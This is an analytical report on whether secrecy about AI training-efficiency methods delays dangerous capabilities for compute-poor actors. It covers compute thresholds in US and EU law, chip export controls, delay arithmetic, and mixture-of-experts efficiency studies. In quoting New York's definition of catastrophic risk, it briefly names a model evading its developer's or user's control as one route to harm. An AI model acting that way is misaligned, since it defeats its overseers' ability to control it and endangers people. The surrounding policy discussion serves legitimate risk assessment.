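# Keeping AI training-efficiency methods secret: does it delay dangerous capability for actors with little compute?

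## Training compute, efficiency multipliers and the barriers built on compute

Training-efficiency methods let a developer reach a given level of AI capability with less computation. They include changes to a model's design, better choice of training data and simpler arithmetic. Some developers publish their methods and others keep them in-house, mostly for commercial reasons, but secrecy may also affect security. Governments now rely on computation to limit who can build the most capable AI systems, or at least to learn who is building them. A method that cuts the computation a model needs makes that model easier to build for the states and groups that governments meant to hold back. If the method stays secret, those actors may have to wait longer. How much longer depends on several quantities that public discussion tends to treat as one.

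### Counting the operations

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the model processes text split into tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts each next token, and its parameters are adjusted to improve the predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is a single operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. A FLOP count measures the amount of computation, not how fast it is done.

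A simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token of training text. Predicting the token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 operations. Working backwards from the error to calculate how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or 4 more. A small model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10 = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

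The formula leaves out failed runs, preliminary experiments and some computation that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once. For a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters for any one token, the parameter count in the formula should be the number used per token (the active parameters), not the total.

### The efficiency multiplier

Suppose someone finds a method that trains an equally good small model with 4 × 10^19 FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10^20. The method's efficiency multiplier is the old compute divided by the new compute, which is 3. Researchers usually call this the compute-equivalent gain. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods in use, relative to a fixed baseline, so a laboratory that uses 10^24 FLOP with this method has 3 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute.

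A multiplier is not very informative without the result, baseline and amount of compute used to measure it. "The same result" might mean the same average error in predicting text or the same score on a programming test, and a method can triple efficiency on one and give no gain on the other. Almost any method looks good against a badly tuned baseline. Some methods have a scale-dependent gain, a multiplier that changes with the amount of compute, so a figure from a small experiment may not apply to a large run, or vice versa. Multipliers also do not always combine, since two methods with multipliers of 2 and 3 give 6 together only if they do not remove the same waste.

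### Operations, chip-hours, data and money

The efficiency multiplier concerns operations. Claims about "cheaper training" often concern something else.

Chip-hours are the easiest measure to confuse with operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and a well-run training job might get 40 per cent of that. At this rate the small model above takes about 83 hours on one chip. If better software raised the figure to 50 per cent, the time would fall to 67 hours, but the operation count would still be 1.2 × 10^20. Using 8-bit numbers, which the chip can process roughly twice as fast, doesn't change the count either, because each multiplication still counts as one operation.

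Using less training data saves compute only if the model processes fewer tokens in total. A developer who gets the same result from half as many tokens, each used once, halves both data and compute. A developer who has only 5 billion tokens and trains on them four times uses less data than one who trains once on 20 billion distinct tokens, but the compute is the same because the model processes 20 billion tokens in both cases.

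Cost in dollars reflects all of these and also the price of chip time. At $2 an hour, the 83 chip-hours cost about $167. At $1 an hour, they would cost half that without any technical advance.

The differences matter because a legal threshold is measured in operations, so a developer can get under it only by using fewer of them. An export control limits chips, and an actor short of chips gains just as much from wasting fewer chip-hours as from cutting operations.

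### Compute thresholds

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons for regulating computation instead of data or algorithms. Large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can deny people chips. Operations can be counted, and their number is a rough proxy for capability. A compute threshold, which relies on this last property, is an amount of training compute above which legal duties or prohibitions apply.

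The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, though the developer may contest the presumption. The European Commission can change the threshold under Article 51(3), but Ansari points out that the Act contains no formula for adjusting it automatically.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), both laws apply the term "frontier" to models that use more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and "large" to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who have further duties. New York's count also includes the developer's fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications after the main training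 run, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports penalties under the New York law of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also notes a similar Illinois law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires independent safety audits.

| Law | Threshold | Applies from | What crossing it triggers | Source |
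|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | August 2025 | Assessment and mitigation of systemic risk; reports of serious incidents | Ansari |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | January 2026 | Reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days; whistleblower protection; for large developers, a published safety framework | The Paypers |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | 1 January 2027 | A transparency report on deployment; incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases; for large developers, also a public safety framework, registration, and summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | National Law Review |

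New York's definition of catastrophic risk is a fair guide to what "dangerous capability" means in this debate. It covers cases where a model materially contributes, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people or to more than $1 billion of damage. According to Mondaq, the model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

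None of the three laws forbids anyone to train a model. They only require a developer above the compute threshold to explain itself to the public or to a regulator. The thresholds lose force as methods improve, because a developer who gets the same capability from 10^24 FLOP falls below all three. They also depend on developers reporting their compute honestly, and Ansari finds no independent technical check on the figures reported in the EU.

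### Chip export controls

Export controls restrict access to hardware. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has revised the rules repeatedly, including twice in 2026. The rules grade chips partly by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H100 and its successor, the H200, each perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so they have a TPP of about 15,800.

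In January 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its export rules for chips of about this strength in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Applications to sell chips to China and Macau now get case-by-case review if the chips score below 21,000 TPP and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, limits that the bureau chose to apply to commercially available products. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to US customers, the buyer must have screening procedures, an independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States, and chips that pass through the United States on their way to China are subject to a 25 per cent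 tariff. The relaxation covers only exports from the United States, and chips already abroad still face a presumption of denial, according to the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (2026). Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain off limits to China, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* (2026).

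US officials approved exports of 879,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested, according to congressional figures in Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Far fewer seem to have arrived. China also restricts imports, to favour its own chipmakers. Financial Express cites Reuters reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter, and that several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. In November Nvidia stopped shipping the licensed chips, without saying why or for how long.

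Even 10,000 H200s, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, perform 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. So the controls do not keep China's largest technology companies below 10^25 FLOP. They can limit how far above it those companies go, and how many runs and experiments they can carry out.

The November rule deals with rented chips. Until then, a Chinese company could remotely use chips in Singapore or Malaysia that it could not have bought. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that such access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, 2026). Under the new rule, anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate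 parent in China, Macau or another country in a restricted group (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). That group also includes Russia, Iran and North Korea. Data centres already selling such access have 90 days to get a licence. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence unless the customer is American, which brings the number of countries under a general licence requirement to about 45 (Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026).

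The rule requires a licence, with case-by-case review, above a limit of 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which takes the conversion from TechCrunch. At 40 per cent of peak, 750 H100s would take about 39 days to perform 10^24 FLOP and nearly 13 months to perform 10^25. The rule would therefore make a large training run on rented chips slow or conspicuous but barely affect a medium-sized one.

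How well the ban on Blackwell chips has held is disputed. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published parameters of leading Chinese models, which suggest that the models were trained on Blackwell hardware. This evidence is indirect and could not show whether the chips were smuggled or rented. Congress may tighten the law. In early December 2026, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills, none of them yet law, to the annual defence package. One would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, another would require a way of tracking exported chips, and the third would restrict chipmaking tools.

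### Who the barriers exclude, and what secrecy would have to do

A compute-poor actor is a state, firm or group with at most about a tenth of the compute of the leading developers. The Paypers names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register in New York, a duty that applies only to developers of models above 10^26 operations, so a tenth means something like 10^25 FLOP or a little more. Three invented actors, differing in the largest training run they can manage, will serve as illustrations:

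- A national laboratory under export controls can spend 10^25 FLOP, the month's work of 10,000 chips just described.
- A smaller firm or state can spend 10^24 FLOP, about 1,000 such chips for a month. Most governments are unlikely to do better soon: Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, put about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems in two countries.
- A small group can spend 10^22 FLOP. Eight rented H100s would do it in about five weeks, for some $14,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

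Suppose that a dangerous capability first appears in a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train with methods everyone knows. To match it, the national laboratory needs an efficiency multiplier of 10, the smaller firm or state 100, and the small group 10,000. If a leading developer's secret method worth a factor of 3 leaked, the multipliers they still need would fall to about 3.3, 33 and 3,300, so the leak alone would not let any of them match the model.

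Developers who keep a training-efficiency method secret delay dangerous capability for an actor with little compute only if four conditions hold for that method and that actor.

- The secret is large. A multiplier of 1.1 makes almost no difference to an actor who needs 10 or 100.
- It works at the excluded actor's scale. If the gain appears only in runs of 10^26 FLOP, the small group loses nothing by not knowing about it.
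- It stays exclusive long enough. The exclusive period runs from a method's first use by its holder until others have a working version, whether through a leak, a departing employee or their own research. Secrecy cannot delay anyone for longer than this.
- No cheaper route to the capability is open. An actor who can download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public), train a copy on a stronger model's outputs, or steal the model outright has no need of the method.

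These conditions are related. If a method works at 10^22 FLOP, outsiders can look for it with experiments of that size, so the secrets most useful to a small group may also be among the hardest to keep exclusive.

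## Theory: how much delay a secret can buy

How long a secret delays an actor depends partly on how fast that actor is catching up without it. If its effective compute is growing quickly, it will soon reach a dangerous capability with public methods. If it is very far behind, it may be unable to use the secret method until years after a leak. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models this catching up, and a small extension of its model gives the delay in months.

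### How a capability spreads

In the model, money buys operations and operations buy performance:

compute budget = f_h(investment)

performance = f_a(compute budget)

f_h is hardware price-performance, the number of operations per dollar. f_a is algorithmic efficiency, which determines how well a model performs for a given number of operations. Both improve over time, so the same investment gives better performance each year. Pilz and colleagues cite an image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train to 93 per cent accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A method with an efficiency multiplier above 1 increases f_a.

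Better efficiency lets more actors reach a fixed level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also raises the performance each actor gets from a fixed budget, which they call the performance effect. Suppose a large developer, a medium-sized company and an individual keep their spending constant. As efficiency improves, the large developer reaches a new capability first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the company has it, the large developer has something better. Large developers therefore stay ahead even as their old capabilities spread, unless performance hits a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more can barely improve them.

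In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz use the term "critical period" for the time between when a capability first appears and when groups with fewer resources reproduce it. They expect this period to be short even if the leaders never share their models, and they want governments to use it to prepare defences.

The basic model assumes that everyone benefits equally from each gain in efficiency, which Pilz and colleagues accept is unrealistic. Large developers can hire more researchers, often find new methods first, and have become reluctant to publish them. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but released almost no such information about GPT-4 in 2023. A secret method improves f_a only for its holder, who gets the performance effect at once. Everyone else gets neither effect until the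 method leaks or someone rediscovers it, so the gap between leaders and followers widens and the critical period gets longer. Pilz and colleagues do not estimate how much longer, because their curves are conceptual.

### The delay from one secret

A rough estimate needs only five quantities. The calculation is original, illustrative arithmetic and not a published result.

- B is the largest training run that the excluded actor can manage today, in FLOP.
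- C is the training compute that the capability needs with today's public methods.
- m is the secret's efficiency multiplier, at the scale of the actor's own runs.
- g is the factor by which the actor's effective compute grows each year from everything else, such as better hardware and other public methods.
- L is the exclusive period in years, counted from today.

Without the secret, the actor has effective compute of B × g^t after t years. It reaches C after

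T0 = ln(C/B) / ln g

If the holder published the method today, the actor would start with m times as much effective compute and reach C after

T1 = ln(C/(B × m)) / ln g

The delay depends on when the method gets out. If L is shorter than T1, there is no delay, because the actor could not have reached C sooner even with the method. If L falls between T1 and T0, the actor reaches C as soon as it gets the method, and the delay is L − T1. If L is longer than T0, the actor reaches C with public methods, and the delay is T0 − T1, which simplifies to ln m / ln g. The length of the training run doesn't affect the delay, since the actor has to train a model in every case.

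A reasonable starting value for g is 4.2. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reported in early 2025 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models was falling by a factor of about 3 a year. Pilz and colleagues report that hardware price-performance doubles every two years, which multiplies this by another 1.4 a year.

The national laboratory from the previous section can spend 10^25 FLOP and wants a capability that needs 10^26. If a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3 were public from the start, the laboratory would reach the capability in about 10 months. Without the method, it would take about 19 months. A developer who keeps the method secret for six months therefore causes no delay. Keeping it secret for about 14 months causes a delay of about 4 months, and keeping it secret forever causes a delay of about 9 months.

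| Actor and largest run | Shortfall | Reaches C if the method is public (T1) | Reaches C without it (T0) | Delay if L = 1.2 years | Delay if L = 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National laboratory, 10^25 FLOP | 10 times | 0.8 years | 1.6 years | 4 months | 9 months |
| Smaller firm or state, 10^24 FLOP | 100 times | 2.4 years | 3.2 years | None | 7 months |
| Small group, 10^22 FLOP | 10,000 times | 5.7 years | 6.4 years | None | None |

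The maximum delay is about 9 months for all three actors, because ln m / ln g does not depend on the actor's size. Size does affect how long the secret must last to have any effect, because a secret delays an actor only if it is still secret when the actor could first have used it to reach the capability. For the small group that is 5.7 years, so a single secret of this size will probably not delay it at all.

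Secrecy starts to delay the national laboratory sooner when the method is worth more. If the method were worth a factor of 10, the laboratory could match the capability on the day it learned the method, so each month of secrecy would delay it by a month, up to about 19 months. Slower growth raises the maximum delay, but the secret must also be kept longer before it causes any delay. If export controls stopped the laboratory from getting better hardware, g would fall to 3 and the maximum delay from the original secret would rise to a year. T1 would also rise, to 1.1 years, so a secret held for 1.2 years would delay the laboratory by only about a month.

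T0 and T1 also depend on whether the model that first showed the capability was trained with the secret method. If the leader needed 10^26 FLOP even with the method, an outsider without it would need 3 × 10^26. Both T0 and T1 would then be 9 months later, with the same maximum delay between them. Some dangerous capabilities may need so little compute that secrecy about training efficiency is irrelevant. Pilz and colleagues mention AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins and took only about 10^20 FLOP to train. They note that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. The small group already has enough compute for a hundred such runs.

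### A steady stream of secrets

Leading developers have many secrets and keep finding more. Suppose that their new methods triple efficiency every year and that they keep each one exclusive for L years. Outsiders are then always using methods that are L years out of date, and their effective compute is lower by a factor of 3^L. At a growth rate of 4.2 a year, the time they need to make this up is

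delay = L × ln 3 / ln 4.2 ≈ 0.77 × L

An exclusive period of six months causes a delay of about 4.6 months, and a year causes a delay of about 9 months. A single secret kept for six months did not delay the national laboratory because the method became public before the laboratory could use it. With a steady stream of new methods, some are always less than six months old and still secret. Together, these improve training efficiency by a factor of about 1.7, which the laboratory still lacks on the day it would otherwise have reached the capability. The small group is in the same position years later, so its delay is also 4.6 months.

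This is an upper estimate because it assumes that leading developers find every improvement and keep them all secret, and that each works as well in small training runs as in large ones. If secret methods contributed only a factor of 1.7 a year and the rest of the yearly tripling came from public research, six months of secrecy would delay actors with little compute by 2.3 months.

Methods also tend to leak gradually. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) treats a follower's progress as the sum of its own research and "algorithmic diffusion", which closes a fixed fraction of the capability gap with the leader every month. Better secrecy would lower that fraction. Ignoring the follower's own research and any further progress by the leader, diffusion would halve the gap in about seven months at 10 per cent a month, or about 14 months at 5 per cent. Even with gradual leaks, the delay still depends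 on how fast methods spread compared with how fast followers progress on their own.

The value of a few months' delay depends on who else is delayed. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) finds that withholding a model's parameters can delay defenders more than the sophisticated actors it is aimed at, who may be able to steal the model or buy access through an intermediary. Secret training methods raise a similar problem, because a small security company that wants to train its own defensive model has no more access to the methods than an attacker does, and may have fewer ways to get them.

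### Secrets compared with larger clusters

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claims far more for secrecy in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicts that within a few years algorithmic breakthroughs will matter more than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger, and he considers protecting them much more important than export controls on chips. He starts from a trend of methods becoming about 3.2 times more efficient each year. He expects American laboratories to be years ahead by default, and if they can protect their accumulated secrets, he thinks these could easily be worth 10 to 100 times the compute. By his estimate, export controls perhaps triple the cost of compute for Chinese developers, while the laboratories leak secrets worth just as much.

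If efficiency improves by a factor of 3.2 a year, a tenfold advantage takes two years to build and a hundredfold one takes four. Aschenbrenner's figures therefore require the leaders to keep practically everything they discover exclusive for two to four years. If methods stay exclusive for only six months, the advantage never exceeds a factor of about 1.8. His claim depends on how long secrets last, so the trend in efficiency cannot support it alone.

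He also argues that some methods do more than multiply the effect of compute. Developers were running short of training text, and he expected that even far more compute would not produce a better model without new techniques, such as reinforcement learning and training on synthetic data. If he is right, T0 is infinite for anyone without those techniques, and the delay is L − T1, which has no upper limit. Keeping such a technique secret for three years would delay the national laboratory by more than two years if it could have reached the capability in 10 months with the technique.

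This is a better argument for secrecy than the one about multipliers, but it also holds only if the secret lasts, and the record so far suggests it may not. OpenAI's o1 was the first "reasoning" model, a kind that typically relies on large-scale reinforcement learning, and several other laboratories released their own within months, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

### Gains that everyone shares

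That essay is mainly about whether laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete with them by being more efficient. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI argues that a new method helps such companies close the gap only if it helps them much more than it helps their richer rivals. If both sides benefit equally from a method, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold.

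Epoch AI doubts that methods favour the smaller laboratories to this extent. Laboratories spend most of their compute on experiments, so those with more compute can test more ideas, and some methods give larger gains in larger runs. The leaders also copy from smaller laboratories, by reading their published research and hiring their staff. A follower that copies a method also has to complete a new training run, which might take three months, while the leader continues to improve. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that copying has not freed them from doing their own research. Epoch AI thinks that distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, narrows the gap more than copying methods does.

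All of this is a plausible account of commercial competition, where being ahead matters most, but a dangerous capability is a fixed target. If everyone gets a method that triples their effective compute, the national laboratory still has only a tenth as much as the leader, but it may reach the capability up to 9 months sooner. A weapon design is just as useful to the laboratory when others have also progressed, unless they use that progress for defence.

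A leaked secret helps the follower more than the leader, who was already using it. The leader, with ten times the national laboratory's compute and a secret that tripled its effective compute, had 30 times the laboratory's effective compute before the leak and has 10 times as much after it. So Epoch AI's test of unequal benefit, applied to leaks instead of new discoveries, gives some support to keeping methods secret.

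### Diminishing returns

Another argument holds that small developers will approach the leaders whatever the leaders do. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000 on a training run, with one whose spending grows by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Both benefit equally from better hardware and methods. The measure of performance is loss, the average error in predicting text, where lower is better. They use a published formula for its relation to compute:

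loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The exponent is small, so each further increase in compute removes less error than the last. As C grows, the first term shrinks towards zero for both developers, and the gap between them eventually shrinks with it. It grows at first, while the richer developer pulls away. The gap is widest when

t = ln[ln(g_h × g_alg × g_i) / ln(g_h × g_alg)] / (0.155 × ln g_i)

where g_h is the yearly growth from hardware (1.4), g_alg the growth from methods (2.8) and g_i the growth in the richer developer's spending. These values put the peak a little over three years after the two developers started with equal budgets. An older estimate of the exponent puts it at about ten.

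Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence for convergence in released models. Among models that cost roughly the same to run, the best had come much closer to the overall leaders on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning. When they grouped models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow. They are also unsure whether the argument applies to models trained by reinforcement learning or on synthetic data, which can learn things not found in human text.

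The more important limitation for secrecy is that closing a small gap in loss can take a lot of compute. The formula gives a loss of about 1.80 for 10^26 FLOP and 1.84 for 10^25. Tripling the national laboratory's effective compute lowers its loss only from 1.84 to 1.82. But if the dangerous capability appears only at 1.80, the laboratory needs ten times its present effective compute, and a secret method that triples effective compute accounts for up to 9 months of the wait. Diminishing returns shrink the difference between two models' scores, but they don't make the weaker one reach a fixed threshold any sooner.

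*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, shows that convergence depends on the choice of measure. The gap must eventually vanish on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. On a measure without a limit, under mild conditions, it vanishes only if performance grows more slowly than log log C, an extremely slow rate. The length of task a model can complete has no upper limit and appears to grow much faster than that, so a richer developer can keep extending its lead. The same skill can have measures of both kinds. Chess programs may keep getting stronger indefinitely, but a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, so the extra strength no longer matters against human opponents.

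Some dangerous capabilities enable most of their possible harm once a model reaches a certain level. For example, once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon, a better model adds little. Small developers will eventually reach that level, and Fogelson and colleagues conclude that compute controls can only delay capabilities of this kind. Other threats have no obvious limit, such as how many targets an attacker can hit or how quickly it can exploit a weakness. A leader's advantage in these areas may last, and may be useful for defence.

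Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that proprietary methods could substantially slow small developers' catching up, but argue that these developers still converge in the long run as long as shared progress does not stop entirely. This is true, but convergence may take a very long time. If no new method ever became public and outsiders found none of their own, their only growth would come from hardware, at a factor of 1.4 a year. The national laboratory would then need nearly seven years to make up a factor of 10, instead of 19 months, and the small group would need about 27 years to make up a factor of 10,000.

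### The rebound in spending

The calculations so far hold the excluded actor's spending constant, but better methods may change how much people spend. In an early 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that cheaper training would increase demand for chips. Many commentators had expected it to reduce demand when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. A better method makes a large training run more rewarding because the resulting model is more capable. It also makes AI services cheaper, so customers buy more of them. Total spending rises if AI can readily replace other things that people pay for, above all human labour.

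Epoch AI's main evidence is that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while methods were improving rapidly. That rules out the idea that efficiency always reduces spending, but it does not show that efficiency caused the increase, since investors were also responding to what larger models could do. Epoch AI itself describes a reversal in spending on computers, which grew to about 1 per cent of the American economy by 2000 as computing became cheaper, then fell as a share once most customers had what they needed.

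A rebound could make secrecy more or less effective. Suppose publishing a method that triples effective compute persuaded the national laboratory to double its budget. Publication would then multiply the laboratory's effective compute by 6, and permanent secrecy would delay it by up to 15 months instead of 9. If the laboratory were going to double its budget every year regardless, its effective compute would grow 8.4-fold a year, and the same secret could delay it by at most 6 months. Both cases assume that the laboratory can buy more chips with the extra money, which export controls are supposed to prevent. A small group renting eight chips faces no such limit and can double its budget for another $14,000.

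## Experiments on sparse mixture-of-experts training

The delay calculations above used a hypothetical method with a multiplier of 3. Mixture-of-experts training is a real method with a multiplier of roughly that size, which several teams have measured. It produces sparse models, in which only a fraction of the parameters are active at once. This is now the dominant design for large language models, according to *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Ling team at the Chinese company Ant Group.

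### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. An ordinary, or dense, layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. A mixture-of-experts layer keeps the attention but replaces the single feed-forward network with many, called experts, and adds a small component called the router.

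DeepSeek (2024) describes the steps in the technical report on its V3 model:

1. The router compares the token's vector with a reference vector for each expert and turns each comparison into a score between 0 and 1.
2. It picks the experts with the highest scores. V3 picks eight.
3. Only the chosen experts process the token.
4. The layer divides each chosen expert's score by the sum of the chosen scores, multiplies the expert's output by the result, and adds up the outputs.

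Suppose four experts score 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for some token and the router picks two. The first two experts process the token, and their outputs get weights of 0.6 and 0.4. V3 also has shared experts, which process every token.

Without correction, a router can send most tokens to a few experts. The other experts then learn little, and because different chips hold different experts, most chips sit idle while the overloaded ones finish. The usual remedy adds a penalty for imbalance to the error that training minimises, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gives each expert a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when it picks experts. After every training step, the bias falls slightly for overloaded experts and rises for underused ones. If the second expert's bias in the example had fallen to −0.4, its score for selection would be 0.2, and the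 token would go to the first and third experts. Their weights, 0.75 and 0.25, would still come from the original scores. DeepSeek also keeps a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

### Why compute follows the active parameters

If the router does not pick an expert for a token, that expert does no multiplications for it, either when the model predicts the next token or when it works backwards from the error. The training-compute formula therefore counts only the active parameters. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026), a study of a different type of sparse model, drops the total parameter count for this reason.

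DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and its main training run used 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Training a dense model with 671 billion parameters on the same tokens would have taken 6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 18 times as much as V3. That dense model would probably have performed better than V3, so 18 is probably too high an estimate of the method's efficiency multiplier. The multiplier should compare V3 with the dense model that matches its performance using the least training compute, which must have far fewer than 671 billion parameters.

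In smaller models, the ratio of total to active parameters can be much larger than the compute saving. According to Tian and colleagues, an earlier DeepSeek model with 16 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active, performed about as well as a dense model with 7 billion. It had nearly six times as many total parameters as active ones, but it reduced compute by a factor of only about 2.5.

Whether sparse training kept V3 under the EU's legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP depends on the true multiplier. V3 used about a third of that amount. If sparse training is worth a factor of 2, an equally good dense model would have needed 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP and also stayed under the threshold. If the multiplier is above about 3, the dense model would have exceeded it.

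### Controlled comparisons

Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, trained more than 280 models, dense and sparse, on the same collection of educational web text. The largest had 2.7 billion active parameters or 5 billion in total. The sparse models had up to 32 experts, each as large as the feed-forward network it replaced, and used one per token. The team set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, separately for each model size and number of experts. Then they fitted a formula for the loss:

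loss = m × N^μ + n × D^ν + 1.36

N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other four quantities depend on the number of experts, and the two exponents are negative, so loss falls as either N or D grows. For any compute budget, more experts gave a lower loss, provided the model had fewer active parameters and trained on more tokens. With 10^22 FLOP, the best dense model has 18.8 billion parameters and trains on 89 billion tokens, while the best model with 32 experts has 12.2 billion active parameters and trains on 137 billion tokens.

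The following efficiency multipliers are this report's own calculations from the paper's published coefficients. At 10^22 FLOP, a dense model needs about twice as much compute to match a model with 8 experts and about 3.5 times as much to match one with 32. The paper's largest training runs used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, so these figures extrapolate to about 20 times more compute than it tested.

Tian and colleagues report larger gains. They trained more than 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters, and first found good learning rates, batch sizes and ratios of data to parameters separately for dense and sparse models. They then varied one feature of the sparse design at a time, in runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. The most important feature was the activation ratio, the share of experts that process each token. Loss kept falling as they lowered this ratio to 0.8 per cent, the lowest they tried.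 Splitting the experts into smaller ones also helped up to a point, beyond which it made results worse.

Their formula predicted a multiplier of more than 7 at 10^22 FLOP for a model with many small experts and an activation ratio of about 3 per cent. To test this, the team trained a sparse model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, both on the same trillion tokens. The two models' final losses differed by about 0.01, which corresponds to only about 15 per cent more compute on Ludziejewski and colleagues' dense curve. On a large set of tests, the sparse model averaged 45.5 and the dense model 44.0.

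That is good evidence for a large gain, but the average combines large differences in both directions. The dense model scored 48.0 to the sparse model's 35.7 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, while the sparse model led by 16 points on a programming test. The factor of 7 is also only the ratio of active parameters. It leaves out additional work in attention that grows with the length of the text, and the models' published dimensions imply that the dense model does only 2.8 times as much of this work. Including it would lower the ratio to between 5 and 6 for texts that fill the models' 8,000-token window.

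In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (October 2026) compared 64 sparse and dense configurations on up to 200 languages. Adding languages usually makes a model worse at those it already handles. With the same number of active parameters and the same number of tokens per language, going from 12 languages to 200 raised the loss by 83 per cent less in a model with 32 experts than in a dense one. This difference in loss does not convert directly into a compute multiplier, but it suggests that sparse training helps more on varied data. Comparing sparse and dense models on one clean collection of English text may therefore understate the gain from sparse training for a general-purpose model.

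### Why the estimates range from 2 to 7 and beyond

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use a multiplier of 2 for sparse training in their account of progress between 2012 and 2023. They based this figure on a cautious reading of earlier studies rather than measuring it, because routing and load balancing are hard to get right in very small models. One of those studies found slightly less than 2 for image recognition, and another found substantially less for language. They excluded a report of larger gains because it did not compare models at equal compute. They also say that newer ways of increasing the number of experts, which fall outside their period, might give gains that depend on scale.

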